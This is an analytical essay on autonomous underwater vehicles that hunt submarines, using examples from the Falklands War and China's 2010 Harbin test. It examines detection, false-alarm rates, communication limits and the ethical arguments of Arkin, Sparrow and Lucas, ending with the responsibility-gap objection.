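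Nobody has publicly documented an autonomous strike on a nuclear-powered submarine. The closest reported event is a Chinese field test in 2010, in which an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) reportedly attacked a dummy submarine without human guidance. Navies keep much about submarine operations secret, but the loss of a nuclear-powered submarine and its crew would be hard to hide for long.

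## How would a machine find, identify and strike a submarine on its own?

A crew that wants to sink a submarine has to detect something, identify it, decide whether to attack and hit it. An autonomous UUV would have to do the same using only the software and orders loaded before launch. Engineers automated a simple version of this sequence decades ago in the CAPTOR mine. A vehicle that travels for weeks has a harder job, mainly because it will come across many more things it should leave alone.

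### Detection

Light and radar don't reach far under water, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender's position. Temperature, pressure and salinity vary with depth and bend the path of sound, so a ship can miss a nearby submarine and hear one much farther away.

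On a crewed submarine, computers help to identify and track possible targets, but sonar operators still listen, watch the displays, make the important judgements and retune the sonar as conditions change. South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* quotes Liang Guolong, a professor at Harbin Engineering University, as saying that without a crew, every subsystem, from target detection to the control of the sonar's settings, needs "completely independent decision-making capabilities". Liang thinks this makes some traditional submarine technology useless to an uncrewed vehicle.

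Furgolle thinks the sonar on an underwater drone is less of a problem than using the data it collects, above all to classify objects without outside help. He writes that these drones use much the same sonar as submarines and remotely operated vehicles, although it has to be very compact and use little power.

### Classification

Sailors call anything their sensors pick up a "contact". It may be a submarine, a trawler, a whale or a wreck. To identify it, a crew can compare its sound with recordings of known vessels, track its movements, ask headquarters whether any friendly submarine is in the area and, if it is a ship on the surface, go and look.

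A visual check can prevent an attack on the wrong ship. The National Interest's *A True Story of a Carrier and Sub's Game of Cat-And-Mouse* describes how the British submarine HMS Splendid hunted Argentina's aircraft carrier during the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina. On 4 May, Splendid's sonar picked up what seemed to be the carrier and its escorts. By the time the submarine was close enough to fire, all but one large, slow ship had entered Argentine territorial waters, where the British crew could not attack. Splendid came up to periscope depth to check the remaining contact before firing, and the crew saw that it was a cargo ship, the Formosa.

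Both people and machines have to identify a submerged submarine mostly by sound, because they can't see it through a periscope. A machine would compare the sound with its target profile. Furgolle reports that underwater object recognition is improving but still lags behind the equivalent technology on land and in the air. One likely reason is a shortage of examples to learn from. Tanks are easy to photograph, but navies keep recordings of submarines secret, and they will have recorded an enemy's quietest submarines least.

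Navies also avoid some of the problem by controlling which vessels are allowed where. *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War*, a US Naval War College paper, recounts a British argument over how to do this. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the task force, wanted his submarines to roam freely in search of Argentine ships. To stop them from sinking each other, he would have forbidden them to attack any submerged contact. The fleet's headquarters at Northwood, near London, refused and gave each submarine its own section of the sea.

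The Argentine rules were almost the reverse of Woodward's. According to the blog Argentina at War, the crew of the submarine San Luis initially had to identify a target positively before firing, but were to presume that any submerged contact was an enemy. A programmer could easily give a UUV the same rule, but it would work only if the programmer could be sure that no friendly or neutral submarine would enter the area at any point in the mission.

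### How often an alarm would be wrong

When real targets are rare, even a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms. This rarity contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a UUV meets 200 harmless contacts and one hostile submarine. Its classifier raises an alarm for 95% of hostile submarines (its sensitivity) and 2% of harmless contacts (its false-alarm rate). On average, the harmless contacts will produce 200 × 0.02 = 4 false alarms, and the submarine will produce 0.95 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 4), or about 19%. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, they can expect only 0.2 false alarms, and the chance rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2), or about 83%.

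False alarms are a bigger problem for a one-way vehicle because it can attack only once. If it attacks at the first alarm, and contacts arrive in random order, it will often destroy itself on a false alarm before it encounters the submarine.

| | False-alarm rate of 2% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | 4 | 0.2 |
| Expected true alarms | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a given alarm is right | 19% | 83% |
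| Chance that the vehicle destroys itself on a harmless contact | 77% | 10% |
| Chance that it attacks the submarine | 23% | 86% |

(In the remaining cases, the vehicle never attacks anything.)

Higher sensitivity would barely help. Even with 100% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, an alarm would be right only 20% of the time. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more real submarines. They could also require two alarms in a row for the same contact. If the errors were independent, this would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 19% to about 92%. But they probably wouldn't be, since a whale or a wreck that resembled a submarine the first time is likely to do so again.

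The result depends heavily on how many harmless contacts there are. If there is no hostile submarine in the area, every alarm is false, however good the classifier is. UNIDIR's 2015 paper warns against relying on the sea being relatively "uncluttered", which is why some experts expect autonomous weapons to appear there first. Most of the ocean is empty, but the parts that matter most to navies tend to be crowded or contested, and uncrewed vehicles will add to the traffic.

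### False contacts in the Falklands

The Falklands War is one of the few real tests of submarine hunting since 1945, and trained crews did the hunting. Argentina had only two submarines fit for operations. British forces disabled one, the Santa Fe, on 25 April after a helicopter crew caught it on the surface. The other, the San Luis, was a small diesel-electric submarine with a broken fire-control computer and an inexperienced crew. It stayed at sea and survived the war.

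On 1 May San Luis fired a torpedo at British warships and missed. The British response lasted 20 hours, according to *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War*. In *Shallow Waters, Big Lessons*, Palombella (2025), a retired Italian admiral and submarine commander, writes that the submarine lay silent on the seabed at about 70 metres while helicopters and frigates attacked false contacts above. Palombella lists whales, wrecks and flocks of seagulls among the things the British fired at while searching for San Luis. *How the Falklands War (Thanks to a Stealthy Submarine) Could Have Gone*, in The National Interest, reports that the British used thirty depth charges and numerous torpedoes on 1 May, killing several whales.

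According to the blog Naval Gazing, sonar conditions were good on another occasion, but a trawler and 180 contacts with marine life confused the British enough for San Luis to slip past. Totals for the whole war are less reliable. *ASW and 1982 South Atlantic War*, a forum post that cites no source, lists 314 contacts, against which the Royal Navy used 27 torpedoes, 39 depth charges and 15 salvoes of mortar bombs. If that is roughly right, the real ratio of false contacts to submarines was close to the one in the example above. The War College paper gives no total, but it quotes a judgement that the British used most of their ordnance on suspected contacts and that most of these were false.

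The Argentines had the same trouble. On 8 May the crew of San Luis fired a torpedo at what they thought was a submarine, and twelve minutes later they heard an explosion from that direction. Britain lost no submarine in the war, and the torpedo may have hit the seabed.

These events don't prove that a modern classifier would do as badly. Sonar and computers have improved much since 1982, and San Luis was hiding in shallow, noisy water, which is much harder to search than the deep ocean. The British also had good reason to fire at doubtful contacts, because losing an aircraft carrier would have been far worse than wasting a torpedo on a whale. A UUV hunting submarines far from its own fleet would have no carrier to protect, so its owner could not use that reason to justify so many mistaken attacks.

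### Attack submarine or ballistic-missile submarine?

After detecting a submarine against the background noise, a crew or a machine has to distinguish it from other submarines to identify its type. Submarines resemble each other much more closely than they resemble whales. Attack submarines and ballistic-missile submarines are both long steel cylinders with a reactor, pumps, turbines and a propeller or similar device, and their designers try to make both as quiet as possible. Navies also often reuse equipment between the two types. Britain's Astute-class attack submarines, for example, use a type of reactor originally developed for its Vanguard-class ballistic-missile submarines.

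Ballistic-missile submarines are usually larger than other submarines, and each class, perhaps even each vessel, has its own acoustic signature. But a listener needs a shorter range or better conditions to make out that signature than to detect a submarine, and can match it only if somebody has recorded that class before. Active sonar could give some idea of size, but the strength of the echo also depends on the angle of the hull, and the pulse would alert the crew.

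A classifier that correctly identifies a submarine's class may still be wrong about the weapons aboard. The US Navy built eighteen Ohio-class submarines to carry nuclear ballistic missiles and later converted four of them to carry conventional cruise missiles. The converted submarines have essentially the same hull and propulsion as the others.

Errors in identifying a submarine's type add to errors in detection. Suppose that a quarter of the submarines in an area carry ballistic missiles and the rest are attack submarines, and that software identifies the type correctly nine times out of ten. Out of 40 submarines, it would correctly label 27 of the 30 attack submarines and mislabel one of the 10 ballistic missile submarines as an attack submarine. One in 28 of the submarines on its list of attack submarines would therefore be carrying ballistic missiles. Whether that is tolerable depends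 on the consequences of striking one by mistake, which could include nuclear escalation.

A human crew would face the same acoustic problem, but it could follow the contact for days, ask for intelligence about which submarines had left port, or decide not to fire. Engineers could also program a machine to hold fire whenever its identification is uncertain. But the identification of a quiet submarine might be uncertain nearly all the time, and a navy that had paid for the weapon would be tempted to let it fire with less certainty.

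### The decision, and why nobody may be able to check it

After a crew identifies a target, the captain still has to decide whether to attack. That decision often depends on facts that sensors can't detect, such as whether the rules have changed or the war has ended.

On 1 May 1982, for example, the British submarine HMS Conqueror found the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone that Britain had declared closed around the Falkland Islands. The crew reported to the British headquarters at Northwood, followed the cruiser until new rules permitted an attack, and sank her the next day. Another British submarine, HMS Spartan, had earlier watched an Argentine ship apparently laying mines off the islands' capital on four consecutive days, but the rules then in force did not allow her to fire.

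The War College paper lists eight sets of British rules between 12 April and 12 May. A UUV that left port under the first set and stayed out of contact would have missed seven changes in a month, although not all of them concerned submarines. Some changes widened the list of permitted targets, so a vehicle that missed them might only have passed up targets it was allowed to attack. But a vehicle that had not received news of a ceasefire could restart the fighting.

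Radio cannot solve this problem because seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. A radio signal loses about 63% of its strength over a distance called the "skin depth". In seawater, this is roughly a centimetre for GPS signals, less than two metres at 20 kilohertz and about 30 metres at 76 hertz, a frequency that the US Navy once used to contact its submarines. GPS and satellite links therefore stop working almost as soon as a vehicle dives. The lowest frequencies get through, but they carry very little information and, as Furgolle notes, require antennas at least several kilometres long, which no small vehicle can carry.

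Sound is the main alternative. It travels at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the reply takes another ten. That would often be fast enough for a supervisor to approve or veto an attack. Limited range and capacity are bigger problems. Furgolle describes vehicles that can classify and locate a target with sonar, then send the result as a short text message through a chain of acoustic relays. A supervisor would receive the software's conclusion, but probably could not hear the recording and judge it independently. The relays must also already be in place, which is unlikely in waters that an enemy controls.

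A vehicle can instead surface to use the radio. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes one that spends days under water before surfacing to send data and collect new orders. A vehicle could also put up a mast, release a buoy or tow an antenna at shallow depth, but Furgolle considers none of these particularly suitable for small vehicles. Whichever method it uses, the vehicle is easier to detect while communicating, and its target may leave in the meantime.

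Even where a better link is possible, navies may not want one, because a silent vehicle is harder to find and has no link for an enemy to jam or take over. But its owner cannot update its orders, check that it is working properly or know where it is. UNIDIR concludes that the ability to operate without communication may be both the most useful and the most worrying feature of these weapons.

Aerial drones often use autonomy as a backup, as they do in Ukraine when jamming breaks the link to the operator. Under water, there may be no usable link for most of the mission, so a navy that wants to attack at long range without a crew has a much stronger reason to let the machine decide, but also much less chance of correcting its mistakes.

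Good communications don't guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the crew of an American warship with the Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They had a radio, and a person gave the order to fire, but they had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

### The attack

A crewed submarine normally attacks by firing a torpedo from a distance, and the crew may steer it through a trailing wire. Such an attack can easily fail. The wires on San Luis's torpedoes broke shortly after firing, and there is evidence that the crew had prepared some of the torpedoes incorrectly, so they could not have exploded. A one-way UUV doesn't need a wire, but it must travel all the way to the target itself, and most UUVs are far too slow to catch a nuclear-powered submarine that is moving away.

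The US Navy gives the speed of its Virginia-class attack submarines as more than 25 knots, or 46 km/h, and keeps the maximum secret. A submarine at that speed would pull 31 kilometres further ahead of an Orca every hour, since Horowitz lists the Orca at 15 km/h. Even China's largest designs, at their claimed speed, would fall 9 kilometres further behind every hour. China's AJX-002 has an estimated top speed above 25 knots, but a vehicle that relies on stored energy probably could not sustain that for long.

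A nuclear-powered submarine can travel fast for days. HMS Spartan sailed on 1 April 1982 and was monitoring the approaches to the Falklands' capital by 11 April. The voyage from European waters is more than 10,000 kilometres, so it must have averaged over 40 km/h for about ten days.

Submarines do not usually travel that fast on patrol, because speed makes them noisy. A UUV might keep up with a slow one for a while, but the crew could speed up and escape if they noticed it. Pursuit is therefore usually implausible, and a UUV would have a better chance if the submarine happened to come towards it. Liang's team suggested something similar, that a version of their vehicle could lie on the seabed until a war began. It would then be very much like a mine. The wait would also lengthen the time between the last human decision and the attack, making it more likely that the orders were out of date.

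After a strike, the owner might not find out what the vehicle had hit. The crew of San Luis heard an explosion where they expected one but had not sunk anything. A vehicle that destroys itself cannot send a report, so its owner might learn of a mistake only when another government announced that it had lost a submarine.

### The Harbin test

Liang and his colleagues at Harbin Engineering University have reported a 2010 test of the whole sequence at sea. The details became public only in 2021, when the Chinese authorities partly declassified the military-funded project and the team published a paper in the university's own journal. The South China Morning Post worked out from partial coordinates on a map in the paper that the test site was off Fujian province, in or near the Taiwan Strait.

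The researchers programmed the vehicle to patrol a fixed route about 10 metres below the surface. Elsewhere, they placed a mock submarine that imitated the noise of a real one. When the vehicle's sonar picked up this noise from a distance, the vehicle switched to a combat mode. It circled and pointed its sonar at different sources of sound, while its software processed the sound to filter out background noise and identify the target. It then fired a torpedo, which hit the mock submarine. For safety, the torpedo carried no explosive.

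The team says this was China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine in open water without human involvement. If their account is accurate, a machine carried out every step from detection to a hit on its own sixteen years ago, using computers much weaker than today's. That is fairly strong evidence that the sequence is technically possible. The vehicle fired a torpedo and could have returned, so this was not a kamikaze strike.

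The test provides much less evidence about how well such a vehicle would work in war. The researchers chose the target, its noise and the place, and a device that imitates a submarine is presumably easier to recognise than a submarine whose crew is trying to stay silent. The newspaper's account mentions no evasive manoeuvres and no friendly or neutral submarines that the vehicle had to avoid attacking. Only the people who built the vehicle have vouched for the result, and the account doesn't give the number of failed attempts, if there were any.

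A single hit is also weak statistical evidence, because a vehicle that succeeds only one time in twenty could still hit on its first attempt. Showing that false alarms are rare takes far more testing. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the better rate in the example above, researchers would have to test the classifier on about 3,000 independent harmless contacts without a single false alarm. They could do much of this with recordings, but only if the recordings resembled what the vehicle would meet on a real mission.

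### How mature is the technology?

In January 2026, Furgolle judged that fully autonomous military operations under water were still at an "embryonic" stage. Current vehicles can avoid obstacles and change route in response to what they sense, but they mostly react within limits people have set in advance. He thinks the move from automation to real autonomy has "scarcely begun" and will depend on whether AI can combine and interpret information in such an opaque environment. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2023) similarly found that technical problems limited uncrewed vessels in some complex tasks, but predicted that research would overcome them.

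Furgolle, however, defines full autonomy as a vehicle's ability to handle complex missions as well as a human crew and to work with other drones. A one-way strike requires much less. He expects more from specialised systems with a single, clearly defined task, and points to the tactical decision-making of new torpedoes such as France's F21. A vehicle that waits in one place and attacks anything resembling a submarine would be closer to such a torpedo, or to CAPTOR, than to the fully autonomous vehicle he describes.

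A navy might also deploy a vehicle before it works well. Horowitz, writing in February 2026, thinks that China does not yet have the capacity to match its ambition of challenging American undersea power with new technology, but that it is more willing than the United States to field imperfect systems. Advances in AI since then may have improved the software for classifying sounds, but seawater still absorbs radio waves, and better software cannot fully make up for missing recordings of an enemy's submarines. No navy appears to have published a false-alarm rate for an autonomous vehicle that hunts submarines, so outsiders cannot tell whether any existing system is closer to the 19% or the 83% in the example.

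## What is the case for letting weapons choose such targets?

A navy might want a submarine-hunting UUV even if it didn't know how often the UUV would raise a false alarm. Horowitz gives several reasons why navies want UUVs in general. They cost less than crewed submarines, take less time to build and put no crew at risk. Navies can deploy them in large numbers, send them where a crewed vessel would be politically or operationally unacceptable, and plausibly deny having done so. But these advantages come mostly from having nobody aboard, so a remotely controlled vehicle has them too. The case for autonomous weapons also needs a reason for software, rather than a person, to choose the target.

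### When no operator can reach the weapon

The main reason to let underwater weapons choose their own targets is that remote control requires communication. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) supports a ban, but in *Robots and respect* he thinks that the need for radio silence before and during combat effectively rules out a major role for remotely operated submersibles in a future naval war. Remote control has limits in the air too. Long-range drones send so much data that satellite capacity restricts how many can fly at once, and an enemy would probably attack the satellites early in a major war.

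Sparrow also wrote the main study of the ethics of such weapons at sea, *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), with George Lucas, a military ethicist who taught at the US Naval Academy. The two disagree about autonomous weapons in general, but they agree in the study that an uncrewed submersible must be able to operate autonomously to be effective.

The best reply is that a vehicle can operate autonomously without choosing its target. It could navigate by itself and attack only the submarine that a commander selected before launch, and go home if it lost that submarine. It could also just track submarines and report them later. Such vehicles would be useful, though less so than one that can attack whatever it finds. A navy needs the more autonomous kind only to attack new targets in places that neither its messages nor its crews can reach. That need is real, for instance close to an enemy's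 coast, but it is much narrower than the argument implies.

Sparrow and Lucas consider a compromise in which the vehicle contacts a supervisor only when the risk of hitting the wrong target exceeds a set threshold. This requires the software to estimate its own uncertainty, which may be no easier than identifying the target. The vehicle would also have to break its silence just when a submarine was near. They think supervision might work against an enemy that cannot jam or attack communications, but a state with nuclear-powered submarines probably can.

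"Military necessity", as people sometimes call this kind of argument, has a narrower meaning in the law of armed conflict. It permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and only if no other rule forbids it. An attack would not be lawful merely because an autonomous UUV was the only way to reach a certain submarine.

### Reaction speed

Machines also react faster than people. Sparrow notes that air combat already requires decisions within seconds, and that in future perhaps only autonomous weapons will react quickly enough to survive. This is a good argument for a gun like the Phalanx. But the U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation Will Change Sea Power* (2019) points out that machines are fast because they follow rules that ignore context, which people are good at sensing.

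Hunting submarines rarely requires such speed. Suppose a UUV waiting on the seabed can detect a submarine 2 kilometres away, and one passes directly over it at 5 knots (about 9 km/h). The submarine will be within range for 4 kilometres, or about 26 minutes. If an acoustic link were available, a supervisor would usually have time to answer, so the speed argument adds little to the argument about communication.

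### No crew at risk, and a low price

Serving in a submarine is dangerous even in peacetime. Sparrow and Lucas say that removing crews wherever possible is "arguably a moral imperative". Removing the crew also makes the vehicle more effective, because it can be smaller and quieter and doesn't have to return to port to relieve tired sailors. If an attack is legitimate, it is surely better that nobody on the attacking side dies in it.

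But danger to a crew is also a common excuse for attacking on incomplete information. Attackers are supposed to take all feasible precautions against hitting the wrong target, but nobody expects a submarine crew to surface next to an enemy warship to check what it is. Sparrow and Lucas argue that this excuse is much weaker when the vehicle is uncrewed, so its owner might have to make it use active sonar, release sensor buoys, surface for a look or wait for a person's approval. On the strictest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical.

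They reply that it may be unreasonable to demand a precaution that would probably destroy the vehicle, and that other friendly forces may depend on the vehicle for safety. The first reply is weaker for a kamikaze vehicle, because its owner already expects to lose it. But the reply still partly applies, because a vehicle that reveals itself by using active sonar may lose its target.

Removing the crew might also make governments more willing to attack. Governments are sometimes right not to send sailors on a risky mission, even if this frustrates their navies.

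The argument from cost is that cheaper weapons can help a weaker navy compete with a stronger one. Horowitz calls the trend of states buying large numbers of cheaper, accurate weapons "precise mass". AI, new manufacturing methods and the spread of precision guidance have made it possible. He says the Chinese navy acknowledges in internal documents that its crewed submarines are highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) offer it a way to compete without first matching American submarines.

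Suppose a vehicle costs €10 million and only one in 50 sinks a submarine. The attacker would spend €500 million for each submarine sunk, far less than the several billion dollars a new American attack submarine costs. Autonomy matters because a navy might not have enough operators or communication links to control hundreds of vehicles at once.

This calculation assumes that the only loss from the 49 failures is the price of the vehicles. In the earlier example with a 2% false-alarm rate, a vehicle was more than three times as likely to destroy itself on a harmless contact as to attack the submarine. That is tolerable if the contact is a wreck, but not if it is a neutral country's submarine.

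The target's navy can also adapt. In *The Future of Submarine Warfare*, a master's thesis, US Navy commander Rafal (2021) discusses a British think tank's 2016 claim that swarms of cheap drones were depriving submarines of their stealth. Rafal agrees that if navies did nothing, drones could make submarines the hunted, as German U-boats were in the Second World War. But he expects nuclear-powered submarines to remain indispensable if navies give them better stealth and weapons against drones. Decoys could help too. A one-way vehicle that attacked a noise-maker like the mock submarine in the Harbin test would destroy itself without hitting a real submarine. If decoys cost less than the vehicles they attract, the cost advantage shifts to the defender.

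### Arkin's humanitarian argument

The best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks they could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when there is doubt. It may have better sensors than a person. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also monitor the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

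A Pentagon official quoted in *Warfare* made a cruder version of the argument in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." But not forgetting orders is a serious defect in a UUV that hasn't received news of a ceasefire, because it would still follow its orders to attack.

Arkin argues that if autonomous weapons were better than soldiers at sparing innocent people, we should use them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin writes that there might then even be "a moral imperative" to do so. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that these weapons are better than soldiers at this, or will be.

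The conditional claim is appealing because, if there are two ways to carry out the same legitimate attack, the one that kills more bystanders is hard to defend. Sparrow objects that this relies on consequentialism, a controversial moral theory that judges acts only by their results. Many people think it also matters whether a person makes the decision to kill, which is a separate objection. Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so making fewer mistakes is not enough. But no human crew is perfect either, so this standard would also rule out crewed submarines.

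A better objection is that, to justify removing the person, an autonomous weapon would have to do better than a soldier aided by good software, not just a soldier acting alone. Arkin (2015) himself suggests that software could advise soldiers on ethical decisions.

The evidence for the empirical claim is mostly evidence that people behave badly. Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq:

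| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mistreating noncombatants (hitting or kicking them, or damaging property, when not necessary) | About 10% of both groups | About 10% of both groups |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

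Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. These figures show that troops' conduct could improve, but they don't measure how a machine would have behaved in the same places. Arkin admitted that it was "too early to tell" whether his own project would succeed. He listed several unsolved problems, including how to turn the law into rules that a machine can apply and how to tell fighters from civilians.

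No public test seems to compare an autonomous weapon with trained crews on the same submarine contacts. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could play the same recordings to sonar operators and to the software, then count how often each would have attacked something harmless and how often each missed a real target. Navies may have done this in secret, but outsiders can't count unpublished results as evidence.

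The survey is also less relevant at sea. Sailors in the deep ocean are not going to assault civilians or destroy homes, so a machine would have fewer crimes to prevent. Arkin's point about scenario fulfillment applies better there. His example is the American crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a mistake to which this tendency may have contributed. A UUV could also let a doubtful contact go without putting a crew at risk. But if a classifier mistakes one kind of vessel for an enemy submarine, every vehicle with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

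Arkin's conditions are stricter than people who cite him often suggest. In 2015 he supported a moratorium on developing and deploying these weapons until they could outperform people. Even then, he would have allowed them only for narrow missions in high-intensity wars between states, alongside soldiers and with a human override. A UUV hunting submarines in a major war meets the conditions on mission and type of war, but if it is submerged and out of contact, it has no soldiers beside it and no working override.

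### If rivals build them anyway

In an article by the Naval Postgraduate School, an American military university, Arkin says that the United States, its allies and its enemies are developing such systems whether we want them or not. People often conclude that a country that refuses to develop autonomous weapons just leaves them to its rivals. Horowitz expects China's efforts to turn new technology into undersea weapons to mirror American ones over 10 to 15 years, but China could easily end up ahead because its defence industry has fewer constraints and its military accepts more risk.

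If a rival will build the weapon whatever you do, refusing to build it won't stop the rival and may leave you worse off. This argument assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on yours. But the rival might prefer that neither side had the weapon, and be building it only because it expects you to. If you are building it for the same reason, both countries could gain from an agreement not to build it, provided each could check that the other was complying.

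The evidence on whether China would match American restraint is mixed. Horowitz says the US Navy has been slow to adopt uncrewed systems, and China treated this as an opportunity. So unilateral American restraint probably wouldn't achieve much, but China might respond differently to an offer to stop if it does too. Sparrow thinks military competition is driving the development of autonomous weapons, and concludes that a global treaty may be the only way to prevent them. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a UUV that needs a person's approval to attack can look exactly like one that doesn't.

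The argument also rests on the assumption that the best response to a rival's weapon is to build the same one. A UUV that sinks submarines does little to protect your own submarines from enemy UUVs. Decoys and better sensors might do more. Horowitz describes the stealth and striking power of American attack submarines as unmatched, so the United States would have the most to lose if everyone had a cheap weapon that could sink submarines. China has a better reason to want one, since it is trying to overcome that advantage.

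But Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, that competition creates pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately. A navy in a hurry might well skip the thousands of test contacts needed to show that false alarms are rare. Horowitz's warning is also about UUVs in general, not specifically weapons that pick their own targets. A country could match the number of UUVs China has and still have people select the targets, although it would have to forgo some attacks.

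### Why a submarine looks like the easiest target

Many critics of autonomous weapons doubt that software can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. This is extremely hard on land. Sparrow points out that a machine would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even correctly identifying a rifle might not be enough, because in some places civilian men carry rifles as a matter of honour. Whether a person is a legitimate target may depend on what they are doing, what they intend and whether they are trying to surrender.

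A military submarine is a military object by its nature, however its crew behaves. Sparrow and Lucas add that few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and that those few mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. They think robots will be able to distinguish legitimate targets at sea if they can learn to do so anywhere. This argument is strong, because an autonomous UUV in the deep ocean is much less likely to kill civilians than an autonomous drone over a city.

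The lack of protest against the CAPTOR mine gives this view some support, but Sparrow and Lucas warn against reading too much into it. Besides the mine's immobility, they point out that surface crews may have felt they had little to fear from an anti-submarine weapon, and that the mine had never killed a civilian. If an autonomous weapon sank a passenger ship, public opinion could change quickly. Merchant crews might then refuse to sail where such weapons operated, even if the risk was tiny.

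A bigger problem is that a military submarine isn't necessarily an enemy submarine. A weapon must also spare the warships of neutral countries, and Sparrow and Lucas think that this may require judging a vessel's behaviour, including its past movements and how threatening its position is. Only a handful of countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, which makes the task easier, but Australia plans to buy Virginia-class submarines from the United States. If only one of the two countries were at war, recognising the class would not be enough to establish whether an attack was allowed.

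One proposed solution is to let autonomous weapons attack only vessels that are firing. This would protect most neutral vessels, but also nearly every submarine a UUV was likely to find.

An enemy submarine can also stop being a legitimate target. A submerged submarine can't surrender with flags or signal lights as a surface ship can. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that future warships might carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons could recognise, but navies would have to agree on one first. They also argue that it is wrong to attack a vessel too badly damaged to fight, even if it hasn't surrendered. A crippled submarine lying on the seabed while its crew waits for rescue could look much like San Luis in hiding.

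How much this matters depends on whether we think of the UUV as a weapon or as a vessel. Sparrow and Lucas call it a tragedy but not a crime when a torpedo destroys a ship that surrendered after the torpedo was fired. A captain who fires on a ship that has already surrendered commits a war crime. If the UUV is just a slow torpedo, its owner can also offer the excuse that the ship surrendered after launch. But Sparrow and Lucas think this excuse becomes less convincing if days rather than hours pass between launch and attack, and a UUV may be at sea for weeks.

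### The people inside the submarine

There are few civilians in the deep ocean, but the submarine probably has more than a hundred people aboard, so a strike could still kill many people. The legal rule of proportionality usually counts only harm to civilians, but Sparrow and Lucas argue that ethically the lives of combatants count too. Their example is an attack on a base full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. The soldiers are still combatants, but killing them would achieve almost nothing. A UUV could make a similarly pointless attack on a submarine on its way home at the end of a war.

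A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that captains don't normally make a new moral calculation before sinking each enemy submarine. In a full-scale war, a commander can decide in advance that destroying any enemy attack submarine is worth the deaths of its crew. This is a good answer for that kind of war, but it is less convincing for a limited conflict like the Falklands War, in which the British rules of engagement changed repeatedly within a month and the value of sinking a particular ship depended on politics as well as on its weapons.

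Sparrow expects such judgements to remain beyond machines for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks machines might eventually make them better than people can. Both accept that the calculation is simpler at sea than on land, because fewer units take part and each has fewer options. But it becomes very hard again once it includes the crew, the marine environment and the wider war. Currents spread debris in ways that are hard to predict, and the submarine's wreck would contain a reactor. If the submarine also carried nuclear missiles, its owner's reaction could matter most.

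A strike may also leave survivors. Sailors have a long-standing duty to rescue people lost at sea, including enemies, when they can do so without serious danger to themselves. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that large armed UUVs might have to carry inflatable life rafts or emergency beacons, although they accept that nobody expects this of a cruise missile. Neither a kamikaze UUV nor a torpedo could help anyone after exploding, but a crew that fires a torpedo can report where the submarine sank. If a UUV attacked while out of contact, its navy might not know there was anyone to rescue.

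## What are the moral objections?

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the software never attacked the wrong vessel. The two best known are that we can't fairly blame anyone for the deaths such a weapon causes, and that killing people by machine violates their dignity. Philosophers developed both mainly with robots on land and in the air in mind, so it isn't obvious how well either applies to an uncrewed underwater vehicle that sinks a submarine.

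### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows what it is doing and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks there is nobody to charge when a machine does it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

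1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The only candidates are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the commander who sent it, and the weapon itself.
3. We can't fairly blame the programmers, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. They may also have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets.
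4. We can't fairly blame the commander, because the weapon chose the target.
5. We can't blame the weapon, because blame only makes sense if punishment is possible, and we can't punish a machine that is unable to suffer.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that accepting responsibility for killing enemies is the least we owe them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. It allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but not for weapons that routinely cause such accidents.

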